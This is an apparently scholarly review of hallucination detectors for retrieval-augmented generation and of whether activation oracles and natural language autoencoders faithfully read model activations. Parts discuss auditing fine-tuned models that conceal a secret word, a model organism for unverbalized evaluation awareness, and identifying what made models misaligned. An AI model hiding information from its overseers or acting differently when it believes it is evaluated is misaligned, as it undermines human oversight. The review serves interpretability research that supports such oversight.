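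The RAGTruth results have a different weakness, because they combine three tasks with very different hallucination rates. Models hallucinated in 68.6% of the business overviews and about 30% of the answers and summaries. Niu and colleagues' counts imply that a detector that used only whether a response was a business overview would have an AUROC of 0.68 for Llama2-7B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B and 0.77 for Llama2-13B. LUMINA's scores rise in the same order. LUMINA may well use some of this information, because Yeh and colleagues found that the quantity I was higher for business overviews than for summaries.

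Results on single tasks are lower. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, tested several detectors on RAGTruth's questions and summaries separately. With Mistral-7B, ReDeEP reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on questions and 0.47 on summaries. Their own method, which measures the distance between prompt and response activations in one pass, scored 0.69 and 0.60, about the same as a simple entropy measure (0.68 and 0.60). The comparison doesn't include LUMINA, and differences in implementation may explain part of ReDeEP's drop. Still, an AUROC for all of RAGTruth doesn't show how well a detector works within one task.

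Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 false alarms and 50 missed hallucinations. It attributed 64% of the misses to generally low scores on summaries, where most of the text is supported and one invented detail barely changes the average. It attributed another 16% of the misses and 32% of the false alarms to incorrect labels. Another 24% of the false alarms involved poor documents, which left the model to refuse or answer from memory.

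The contribution of the distance E is hard to isolate, but E does seem to carry useful information. Combining E and I worked better than using either alone for all four models. Giving E 80% of the weight worked best for Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, while equal weights worked best for the other two. The choice of random document hardly mattered, as the standard deviation of the results across five choices was below 0.0025. This suggests that averages over whole responses are stable, but a single token could still get very different scores with different documents.

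LUMINA also works when the model computing the score didn't write the response. On responses from Llama3-8B, scores from Llama2-7B were as good as or better than scores from Llama3-8B. Scores from Llama2-7B can't show what Llama3-8B relied on while writing, so here they must measure how well the text fits the document according to Llama2-7B.

### Why the first hallucinated token is easier to detect

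Marking individual unsupported words is harder than scoring whole responses, partly because some words in an invented phrase are harder to detect than others. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* tested this on RAGTruth responses from four models, using signals from a single pass. For the first token of a hallucinated span, entropy and perplexity (which is higher for less probable tokens) had AUROCs close to 0.8. For later tokens in the span, no signal had an AUROC much above 0.5. This was true of both the first hallucinated span in a response and later ones.

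A signal can detect the start of a hallucinated span and still score near chance in a token-level test. Half of the hallucinated spans were longer than about six to eight tokens. If the first token of an eight-token span has an AUROC of 0.8 and the other seven have 0.5, the average over the span is 0.54.

However, the test compared the first hallucinated tokens with supported tokens in general. The first word of a name or number is usually harder to predict than the words around it, whether or not it is correct, so some of the 0.8 may reflect the difference between the start of a claim and ordinary text. A fairer comparison would use the first tokens of supported names and numbers. Performance also varied greatly between individual responses, which matters for a monitor that has to judge one response at a time.

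The study didn't test the contrast score, which should have the same difficulty with later tokens. One way around this is to score the start of a claim and apply the result to the rest. Another is to train a classifier that can recognize later tokens from richer information.

### How CORTEX works

CORTEX, which Furumai and colleagues published in June 2026, takes the second approach. Instead of probabilities, it uses internal vectors, which contain thousands of numbers per token, and it learns from labelled examples which changes indicate a hallucination. It has four steps.

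**Comparing the passes.** An open-weight model reads the finished answer with the documents and again without them. For each answer token i, the program takes the vector from the model's final layer in both passes and subtracts one from the other:

Δh(i) = h(i, with documents) − h(i, without documents).

Δh(i) is related to the contrast score but isn't a version of it. A language model uses the final-layer vector at a token's position to predict the *next* token, so Δh(i) doesn't measure how much the documents raised the probability of token i itself. It has both a size and a direction, so it can also show what kind of change the documents caused.

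**Correcting for the prefix.** To allow for information that arrives through the prefix, the program averages the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by how much attention token i pays to each one in the full pass. It then subtracts this average from the token's own change:

c(i) = Δh(i) − Σ a(i, j) Δh(j), summed over earlier answer tokens j.

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j. To illustrate, suppose each vector is a single number, and Δh is 3 at the first mention of "1932" and 0.2 at the second. If 80% of the second mention's attention goes to the first, then c = 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. An invented word might also have a Δh of 0.2 but attend to tokens that the documents barely affected. Its c would then be close to 0.2, so c would distinguish the two words even though their Δh is the same.

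The correction can also mislead, because attention shows where information may have come from but not whether the new claim follows from it. If a model invents a "medal" while attending strongly to "engineer", a word that the document did influence, the medal would look like a repeated fact.

A small neural network classifies each token, taking Δh(i) and c(i) as input and outputting a score between 0 and 1. Furumai and colleagues trained it on tokens labelled as hallucinated or supported, giving the hallucinated ones extra weight because they are rarer.

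**Smoothing the scores.** Annotators usually mark whole phrases, so neighbouring tokens tend to have the same label. CORTEX considers every possible sequence of labels for the answer. Each sequence gets a weight, which is the product of two things:

- for each token, its score s if the sequence labels it as hallucinated, or 1 − s if not;
- for each pair of neighbours, p if their labels match, or 1 − p if they differ.

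A token's final score is the share of the total weight that belongs to sequences labelling it as hallucinated. For token-level detection, Furumai and colleagues set p to 0.993, so each change of label greatly reduces a sequence's weight. If one token in the middle of an answer scores 0.99 and all the others score close to zero, smoothing reduces the 0.99 to about 0.005. Two such tokens in a row would each end up at about 0.33, and three at about 0.98. Smoothing therefore removes isolated false alarms, but it could also remove a correct warning about a single wrong digit. Furumai and colleagues acknowledge that it can also merge separate hallucinations and flag the supported words between them.

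The model that reads the answer doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a newer Mistral-7B read answers by older models, including GPT-4. CORTEX can therefore help judge whether the document supports the text, but not whether the writing model took "Berlin" from the document or from memory, so a claim that passes may still not be grounded.

### Results with and without the smoothing

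Furumai and colleagues used only the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which avoids mixing tasks. Besides AUROC, they report average precision (AP), which summarizes the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated across thresholds. Guessing gives an AP equal to the share of all tokens that are hallucinated, roughly 0.05 here. They found that a simple single-pass signal, the token's negative log-probability, did no better than guessing, with an AP of 0.05 and AUROCs of about 0.47.

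The strongest alternatives were trained detectors that process the answer only with the documents present. SAPLMA trains a classifier on a model's internal vectors. RAGLens first breaks these vectors into many features, few of which are active at once, and selects those associated with hallucination.

In the main comparison, only CORTEX had the benefit of smoothing, and it won at token level in every case. Its AP on RAGTruth was between 0.55 and 0.59, against at most 0.46 for the others. An appendix applies the same smoothing to SAPLMA and RAGLens, which gives a fairer comparison:

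| Detector, RAGTruth tokens | AP: Llama | AP: Qwen | AP: Mistral | AUROC: Llama | AUROC: Qwen | AUROC: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.389 | 0.418 | 0.403 | 0.888 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| RAGLens | 0.427 | 0.458 | 0.424 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.888 |
| CORTEX without smoothing | 0.518 | 0.534 | 0.486 | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.899 |
| SAPLMA with smoothing | 0.491 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.923 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
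| RAGLens with smoothing | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.526 | 0.930 | 0.929 | 0.927 |
| CORTEX with smoothing | 0.569 | 0.594 | 0.547 | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.924 |

CORTEX still has the highest AP with all three reading models, but with Mistral its lead over RAGLens shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02. RAGLens has a slightly higher AUROC with Llama and Mistral. On HalluRAG, smoothed RAGLens has the higher AP with Qwen (0.767 against 0.752) and Mistral (0.742 against 0.730), while CORTEX has the higher AUROC with all three models. The HalluRAG labels are cruder because Furumai and colleagues had to mark every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated, including any supported words.

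CORTEX scores a whole answer by its highest token score, with weaker smoothing (p = 0.93). On RAGTruth, its AUROCs were 0.90 with Llama, 0.91 with Qwen and 0.89 with Mistral, compared with 0.90, 0.88 and 0.88 for RAGLens. On HalluRAG, with each reading model, at least one single-pass detector had a higher AUROC than CORTEX. The other detectors had the advantage of training on whole-answer labels, which CORTEX didn't use.

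An ablation with Qwen on RAGTruth shows where the improvement comes from:

| Parts of CORTEX used | Token AP | Token AUROC | Answer AP | Answer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δh only | 0.473 | 0.907 | 0.604 | 0.885 |
| Δh and c | 0.534 | 0.916 | 0.691 | 0.901 |
| Δh, c and smoothing | 0.594 | 0.937 | 0.760 | 0.908 |

The plain difference between the passes did about as well as RAGLens, which had a token AP of 0.458 and an AUROC of 0.908 before smoothing. Most of CORTEX's advantage over RAGLens therefore came from correcting for the prefix. This is good evidence that influence through the prefix is a serious problem in practice. It is weaker evidence that a degraded pass is necessary, since RAGLens did about as well as the plain difference using only the full pass.

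### What a trained classifier may have learned

Earlier work had already suggested that a model's internal computation contains information about grounding. Fakepedia, a collection of passages that contradict well-known facts, appeared in 2023. Its creators showed that a classifier could use the model's internal computation to tell whether an answer followed the passage or the model's memory. A simpler single-pass measure is Lookback Lens, which Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, write as

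attention ratio = A / (A + B),

where A is the average attention that a token pays to each prompt token, and B is the average it pays to each earlier token of the response. A low ratio means that the model is looking mostly at its own text. Like the contrast score, this ratio concerns dependence, and a model can attend closely to a passage that it then misreads.

A classifier that receives whole vectors can also learn things unrelated to the document. In HalluRAG, for example, Ridder and Schilling trained classifiers on the internal vectors of the answering models, using balanced data so that guessing would be right half the time. On questions that the passage couldn't answer, accuracy for Mistral-7B was close to 100%, but they point out that the classifier mainly had to recognize whether the model had said "I don't know". On questions that the passage could answer, accuracy was only about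 70%. When they trained a Llama2-7B classifier only on answerable questions and tested it on both kinds, accuracy fell to 48%, which makes sense because the correct label for a refusal differs between the two kinds of question.

These classifiers also transferred poorly between collections. Those trained on HalluRAG and tested on RAGTruth were right 50–53% of the time for Llama2-7B and 55–57% for Mistral-7B. Those trained on RAGTruth and tested on HalluRAG were right 50–55% of the time for Llama2-7B and 58–64% for Mistral-7B. If the classifiers had learned a general sign of unsupported text, they should have done much better. Furumai and colleagues trained and tested CORTEX on each collection separately, so their results don't show whether comparing two passes transfers any better.

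Detectors could use other shortcuts on RAGTruth. In its question-answering part, 510 of Llama2-7B's 989 answers contain a hallucination, but only 48 of GPT-4's do. CORTEX's training and test data mix answers from all six models. Based on these counts, a detector given only the name of the model that wrote each answer could reach an AUROC of about 0.73 for whole answers. A detector without the name could partly infer it from the answer's style. Hallucinations are also more common towards the end of answers, so a word's position is another clue. Neither shortcut is likely to explain all of CORTEX's performance, particularly its ability to locate phrases within an answer, but both could raise its scores and those of the single-pass detectors without any check against the document.

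Subtracting the two passes doesn't remove such information. The documents affect a sentence of general advice differently from a date, so the direction of Δh can indicate the kind of text. In one of Furumai and colleagues' examples, an answer ends with reasonable advice not found in the documents, and CORTEX correctly flags the advice. It could have done so because the documents had little effect on those words, or because advice at the end of an answer was often unsupported in the training data.

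Three controls would help separate these explanations. Training a classifier only on the vectors from the pass without documents would show how much it can learn from the question and answer alone. Training another only on the length of Δh, a single number, would show how much of the detector's performance comes from sensitivity to the source. Testing on answers from a model left out of the training data would limit what the classifier could gain by recognizing which model wrote an answer. Furumai and colleagues don't report any of these tests. Their results show that a trained detector can find unsupported phrases using two passes, but the contrast score on its own might do much worse.

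## Whether activation explanations depend on the activation

Readers can check a claim about a document against the document, but an activation is only a list of numbers, so they can't see whether an explanation came from it or from the explainer's expectations. Comparing the explainer's output with and without the activation is therefore especially attractive. Researchers have removed or replaced activations in several experiments, but they have nearly always compared finished answers instead of the probabilities of individual words.

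### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers ordinary questions about the activations of another model, the *target model*. Karvonen and colleagues build one by adding a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the target model. Given the target's activation v, the injection changes the oracle's internal state h at each placeholder token to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In two dimensions, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), then h′ = (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 0.2) gives exactly the same result, because only the direction of v matters. An experimenter therefore can't weaken the source by shrinking v, or set v to zero, since a zero vector has no direction. Removing the activation means skipping the addition.

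The training set has about a million examples with known answers. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a short stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after it. In the rest, it answers questions about the instructions in a chatbot's system prompt or about simple properties of a text, such as its language. Every example includes activations, so the oracle is never trained on prompts without them. As with a deleted document, the degraded pass may therefore not fairly estimate what the oracle would predict on average.

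One of the hardest tests is a version of the game Taboo in which each of 20 fine-tuned target models gives hints about one secret word but never writes it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Gemma-2-9B named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that uses a model's internals. The prompts don't contain the word either, so the oracle can't find it just by reconstructing the text.

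### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector R(z), which should be as close as possible to h. The loss is the average squared distance:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

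Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, its squared error is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4, and a right angle gives 2.

In the first stage of training, the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from summaries, because untrained copies of the target model produce nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes snippets of text, the verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict that activation from the summary. In the second stage, the verbalizer samples descriptions of new activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activations from these descriptions, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for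 descriptions that lead to a low prediction error. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's starting point helps keep the text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The summaries alone usually gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the second stage raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

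A positive FVE proves that the descriptions depend on the activations. If the verbalizer ignored h, then R(z) would be independent of h, and the loss would be

E‖h − R(z)‖² = E‖h − h̄‖² + E‖h̄ − R(z)‖².

The second term can't be negative, so the FVE couldn't be above zero. Activation oracles have no such built-in check. The proof applies only to whole descriptions, averaged over many activations, so two phrases can carry all the information in a description while the rest of it is guesses.

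An explanation could also encode the information in something like the order of its bullet points, rather than in what its words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### What a second pass could test

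Both kinds of explainer are capable language models that can write a plausible description without any activation. For a finished description, the degraded pass can leave the activation out or replace it, and this choice determines what a drop in probability shows:

| Degraded pass | What a drop in a claim's probability would show |
|---|---|
| No activation | The explainer was less likely to make the claim from the question and its own habits. |
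| The average activation | The claim depends on how this activation differs from a typical one. |
| An activation from another text | The claim depends on this text, or at least on its topic. |
| An activation from the same words in a different context | The claim depends on more than the words nearby. |
| An activation from another model reading the same text | The claim depends on something particular to this model. |

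Verbalizers write several paragraphs, so the same invented claim could pass or fail depending on which sentences come before it. Suppose an explanation of a passage about a dynasty names a king whom the passage never mentions. If the king's name comes first, it might have a probability of 0.05 with the activation and 0.0001 without it, for a score of 6.2. If the explanation has already named the dynasty, the model can guess the king even without the activation, say with a probability of 0.04, and the score falls to 0.2.

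Because the verbalizer samples at random, its tokens will also score above zero on average whether or not the claims are right.

### Passing a benchmark without the activation

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that explainers rely on their own knowledge. The paper tests two methods that came before activation oracles. Patchscopes, which needs no training, inserts one activation into each layer of a model in turn. It is scored as correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the right answer. LIT (latent interpretation tuning) trains a model to answer questions from the activations of all the tokens in a text, much as an oracle does.

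The benchmark asks for simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. As a control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

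LIT never saw the text, so it must still have recovered the country from the activations. But it could then have supplied the currency from its own memory, and the benchmark can't distinguish this from reading the currency out of the target model.

A second control shows that this route is possible. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from layer 15 activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the rebuilt text. This method averaged 64% across the six kinds of fact, compared with 61% for LIT using the same layer.

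To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, details such as nationality and favourite food fitted stereotypes about the person's name. LIT named the right country for 72% of these people, but a model that had never seen the biographies got 36% right from the names alone. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, both the people and the details were fantasy inventions, and both methods scored zero on every question even though the target model had learned the answers.

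They then trained the explainers on fantasy biographies too. Averaged over six questions, LIT was right 24% of the time when the target model had also learned the biographies, and 27% when it hadn't. For Patchscopes, the figures were 35% and 37%. There is no sign that the target's knowledge helped. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for much of these scores.

A contrast score computed against no activation would miss this failure. Suppose the explainer gives "Norway" as a person's country with a probability of 0.50 when it has the activation and 0.02 when it doesn't. The score is 3.2, because without the activation the explainer has no information about which person the question concerns. The score would be just as high if the target model had no information about the person except the name in its prompt. A better degraded pass would use an activation from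 a copy of the target that was never trained on the biographies. If "Norway" remained as likely, the explainer probably supplied the country itself.

### Paraphrase and memory in activation oracles

Oracles have more varied training than LIT, but *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found both problems in the released oracles for Qwen3 models. The paper calls the recovery of nearby words "text inversion", which is an obvious risk for a model that spends more than half its training predicting nearby words.

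To test for answers from memory, Jakkli and colleagues ran an oracle with and without activations on three topics that are censored in China. The oracle gave the censored facts more readily without activations. A plain copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well as the oracle with activations, and sometimes better. As in the Berlin case, the answers are true and the target model may well have represented the facts, but the oracle would have given them without the activations. Three prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

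Another experiment kept the words the same and changed what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model puzzles in a complete version and in a version with a key fact missing. They took 54 neutral fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model lacked information:

| Puzzle | Fragment | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
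| Complete | From the model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the reasoning about the complete puzzle | 57% |

The first and third rows have identical fragments but different puzzles, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It identified what was missing at most once. The verdicts changed more when the wording of the fragment changed, so the activations did affect them, but through the wording rather than through what was missing. A contrast against no activation could therefore still be high here, even though a contrast against the same words in another context would be close to zero.

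Editing the reasoning further back gave a similar result. In 15 cases, Jakkli and colleagues introduced a different mistake so that the model changed course for a new reason. They kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was given.

They also asked the oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the target model wrote them. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the true answer was −8369. The researchers note that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers, but they didn't test this systematically. The contrast score is well suited to testing it. If "10" has a probability of 0.30 with or without the activation, it scores zero. If "138" rises from 0.001 to 0.02 with the activation, it scores 3.0, even though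 the oracle would almost never write it.

In some tests the oracle used more than the text. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to the target model's activations, the oracle detected it at a strength that barely changed the model's output. A language model that read only the output did not detect it. On 15 multiple-choice questions, the oracle also chose the right reason for a change of course 66% of the time, against 47% for a model given only the text, a difference of about three answers.

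Better training may help. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed training data to stop oracles from succeeding by text inversion. They report modest reductions in hallucination and vagueness.

An oracle can also fail to report information that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained on top of a Taboo model rarely recovered that model's own secret word. A low contrast score for a claim may therefore mean only that the explainer failed to use information in the activation.

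### Five ways to measure an oracle's confidence

The Taboo game also gives the most detailed evidence on whether an oracle's probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Before judging confidence, they established that the oracles' answers depend on the activations. Without activations, an oracle gets the same prompt for all 20 target models. If it names each word w with probability q(w), its accuracy is the average of q(w) over the 20 words, which can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. The oracles' actual free-text accuracy was between 22% and 43%.

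They compared five measures of confidence:

1. **Answer probability:** the probability of the answer word in a single answer.
2. **Repeated sampling:** the share of 20 random answers that agree on the most common word.
3. **Stated number:** a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is.
4. **Confidence labels:** the probability of "very high" when the oracle has to choose among five labels.
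5. **Forced choice:** the probability of the best of the 20 candidate words, after rescaling so that the 20 probabilities sum to 1.

Here the AUROC shows how well each measure ranks right answers above wrong ones:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |
| Answer probability | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
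| Repeated sampling | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| Confidence labels | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.813 |
| Stated number | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |

Forced choice was best and the stated number worst on every oracle. Forced choice also raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to the competition between answers that Holtzman and colleagues described, in which generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right word in free text. For free text, they recommend repeated sampling, because the share of samples that agree is the most reliable estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

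The free-text results are weaker evidence about confabulation than the AUROCs suggest. On all four oracles, 98% to 100% of the wrong answers named none of the 20 candidates. They were either empty or words such as "secret", "password" or "yes". Anyone with the list could reject these without a confidence score, and plausible but wrong secret words were very rare. Forced choice is a harder test because every wrong answer is one of the candidates.

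All five measures use only the full pass. A second pass without the activation might help with answers like "secret", which the oracle can copy from its own question. It would help less with words from the target model's prompt. The oracle has access to that prompt only through the activations, so a wrong answer copied from it could have a high contrast score.

### Three measures based on the injection

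In an appendix, Torrielli and colleagues describe three more measures built around the injection itself. The first two use power sampling, which draws answers from the oracle's distribution raised to a power α, making likely answers even more likely. The program repeatedly proposes a new ending for the answer and accepts or rejects it based on its probability under this sharpened distribution.

The acceptance rate is the share of 20 proposals that the program accepts. Chain agreement runs the whole procedure ten times and takes the share of runs that end with the most common answer. The third measure, answer stability, changes the strength of the injection by adding a factor s:

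h′ = h + s · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle gives its most likely answer at s = 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and the confidence is the share of these five answers that agree. With α = 2 for the first two measures, the AUROCs were:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.601 | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.526 |
| Chain agreement | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.808 |
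| Answer stability | 0.763 | 0.725 | 0.495 | 0.682 |

None of these is a contrast score. The acceptance rate and chain agreement keep the activation at full strength. Answer stability varies the activation's strength but never removes the activation, and it compares the chosen words instead of their probabilities. It also gives higher confidence to answers that depend less on the activation. If the oracle copies "secret" from its question, the answer may be the same at every strength and get a confidence of 1. Adding a run at s = 0 would show that the oracle gives this answer without the activation.

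Torrielli and colleagues conclude that the three measures are less useful than the five main ones, which is true of forced choice but too strong as a general statement. All three had a lower calibration error than the stated number on every oracle. Chain agreement separated right from wrong answers about as well as repeated sampling on Qwen3.6-27B, but it took about five times as long and its confidence values were much further from the actual accuracy. The poor results for answer stability don't count against the contrast score, which the study didn't test.

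### Subtracting the activations first

Another way to remove what two models share is to subtract their activations and have the explainer describe the difference. Karvonen and colleagues did this with oracles to find what fine-tuning had changed in a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same idea with verbalizers trained only on single activations.

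The first test used analogies of the form "king − man + woman ≈ queen" to check whether the descriptions follow the vector arithmetic. At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one. In analogies where the third word alone never led the verbalizer to name the expected word, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still named it, so the result wasn't just an association with the third word.

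They then ran Taboo models and their original versions on the same neutral prompts and verbalized the differences. For most of the secret words, the description named the word for at least some tokens. In all four models tested, the best tokens came before the user's message. The text is the same for both models and doesn't contain the secret, so text inversion can't explain these results.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also counted how often each model's descriptions named the other models' secrets, which amounts to swapping the source. Most secrets appeared much more often in descriptions of the model they belonged to. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which the verbalizer mentioned for nearly every model. Without the swap, the verbalizer would have seemed to detect these two secrets successfully.

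The same control helped when they trained the verbalizer further with a bonus for naming the secret, because the bonus could simply teach it to list more nouns. For Qwen2.5-7B, mentions of the right secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on models not used in training, while mentions of other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

This is good evidence that an explanation can depend on a difference between activations, but subtracting activations isn't the same as computing a contrast score. A simple linear model shows why. Suppose the explainer's logit for a word t is w(t)·v + b(t), where v is the injected vector and b(t) is the explainer's fixed preference for that word. For two activations v₁ and v₂,

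- subtracting the inputs gives w(t)·(v₁ − v₂) + b(t);
- subtracting the outputs gives [w(t)·v₁ + b(t)] − [w(t)·v₂ + b(t)] = w(t)·(v₁ − v₂).

Only the second cancels the explainer's preference. Real explainers aren't linear, but subtracting the inputs doesn't remove their habits. The descriptions usually opened with a label for the genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. In a test of identifying what had made three models misaligned, a judge scored these descriptions 2.67 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.18 for an oracle and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models.

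Rescaling also magnifies any noise in the difference when the two activations barely differ, because both kinds of explainer still receive a vector of standard length. In that case, two separate passes would produce almost the same output, and the contrast score would be close to zero.

### Contrastive decoding for explainers

No published study appears to have applied contrastive decoding or classifier-free guidance to an activation explainer. The closest precedent is probably SelfIE, a 2024 explainer that needs no training and appears to score the words it generates by how much the injected vector affects them.

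Other recent work compares answers within one pass or changes the training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment" and takes the difference between the logits of the two words. It averages over both orders to correct for a preference for whichever word comes last. A fixed preference for one of the words would remain, but subtracting the logit difference measured in a pass without the activation could remove it.

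*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task of explaining an activation between two models. The first rebuilds the source text from the activation without seeing any question, and the second answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. Training penalizes the first model for including names and numbers that aren't in the original text. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 0.61 on questions about the text, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle. A person can read the rebuilt text and see where an answer came from, but the first model can still invent details. Because that model is rewarded for reconstructing the text accurately, the method is better suited to recovering what a model read than what it inferred.

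The Taboo game would be a good first test of the contrast score, because every answer is either right or wrong and the possible sources are known. An experimenter could average the oracle's probabilities over all 20 target models instead of deleting the activation. The actual model is one of the 20, so the ratio can't exceed 20 and the score can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.0. Suppose an oracle gives "moon" a probability of 0.30 and "rock" 0.25, but its averages over the 20 models are 0.20 and 0.05. Forced choice would pick "moon", but "rock" has the higher contrast score, 1.6 compared with 0.4. The oracles' results vary greatly by word. With repeated sampling, the oracle for Qwen3-8B identified "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. If part of that gap comes from a general bias towards "moon", the contrast score could correct for it.

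## Whether a claim that matters to the explanation is also true

A contrast score for an activation explainer measures how much the words change when the activation is removed. A natural language autoencoder also allows the opposite test, in which an experimenter edits the description and measures how much the reconstructor's rebuilt activation changes. If changing one claim makes the reconstruction much worse, the reconstruction relied on that claim. Several studies in 2026 used such tests to check whether the claims that reconstructions relied on were also true.

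### How the test works

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, scores a reconstruction ĥ of an activation h by the cosine of the angle between them, rescaled so that chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1:

r = [cos(ĥ, h) − floor] / (1 − floor).

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. A flip test replaces one claim with a false alternative and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. The drop for that claim is

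Δr = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with the claim flipped).

If an explanation scores 0.84, and changing "1932" to "1956" lowers the score to 0.80, the drop is 0.04. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if its drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. A false or unsupported claim can meet this definition, so it is clearer to say that the reconstruction relies on the claim.

The drop is mathematically related to the contrast score. Write p(z | h) for the probability that the verbalizer writes explanation z from activation h, and p(z) for the average of that probability over all activations. If z′ is the edited explanation, Bayes' rule gives

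log p(h | z) − log p(h | z′) = log [p(z | h)/p(z)] − log [p(z′ | h)/p(z′)].

The right-hand side is the difference between the contrast scores of the two explanations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, note that the usual reconstruction reward is log p(h | z) under a simple model, up to scale and a constant. An ideal drop would therefore measure how much better the original wording identifies the activation than the edited wording does. Neither side of the equation has a term for truth. For real autoencoders the relation is only approximate, because the reconstructor's model is so simple.

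### Deleting claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and judge whether the text supported them. They then removed one claim at a time, instead of flipping it, and measured the increase in reconstruction error. On average, removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

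Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these results reflect closeness to the topic rather than truth, because a reconstructor that responded to truth would treat all false claims alike. This doesn't quite follow, because a claim that names the wrong king of the right dynasty is partly true, and a measure of partial truth would produce the same ranking. They argue more convincingly that if training rewarded true claims more than false ones, the share of false claims should fall during training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat.

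Two simpler clues identified true claims better than chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often each claim in the final explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. Repeated claims were more often true. Claims about themes were also more often true than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still close to the text's subject.

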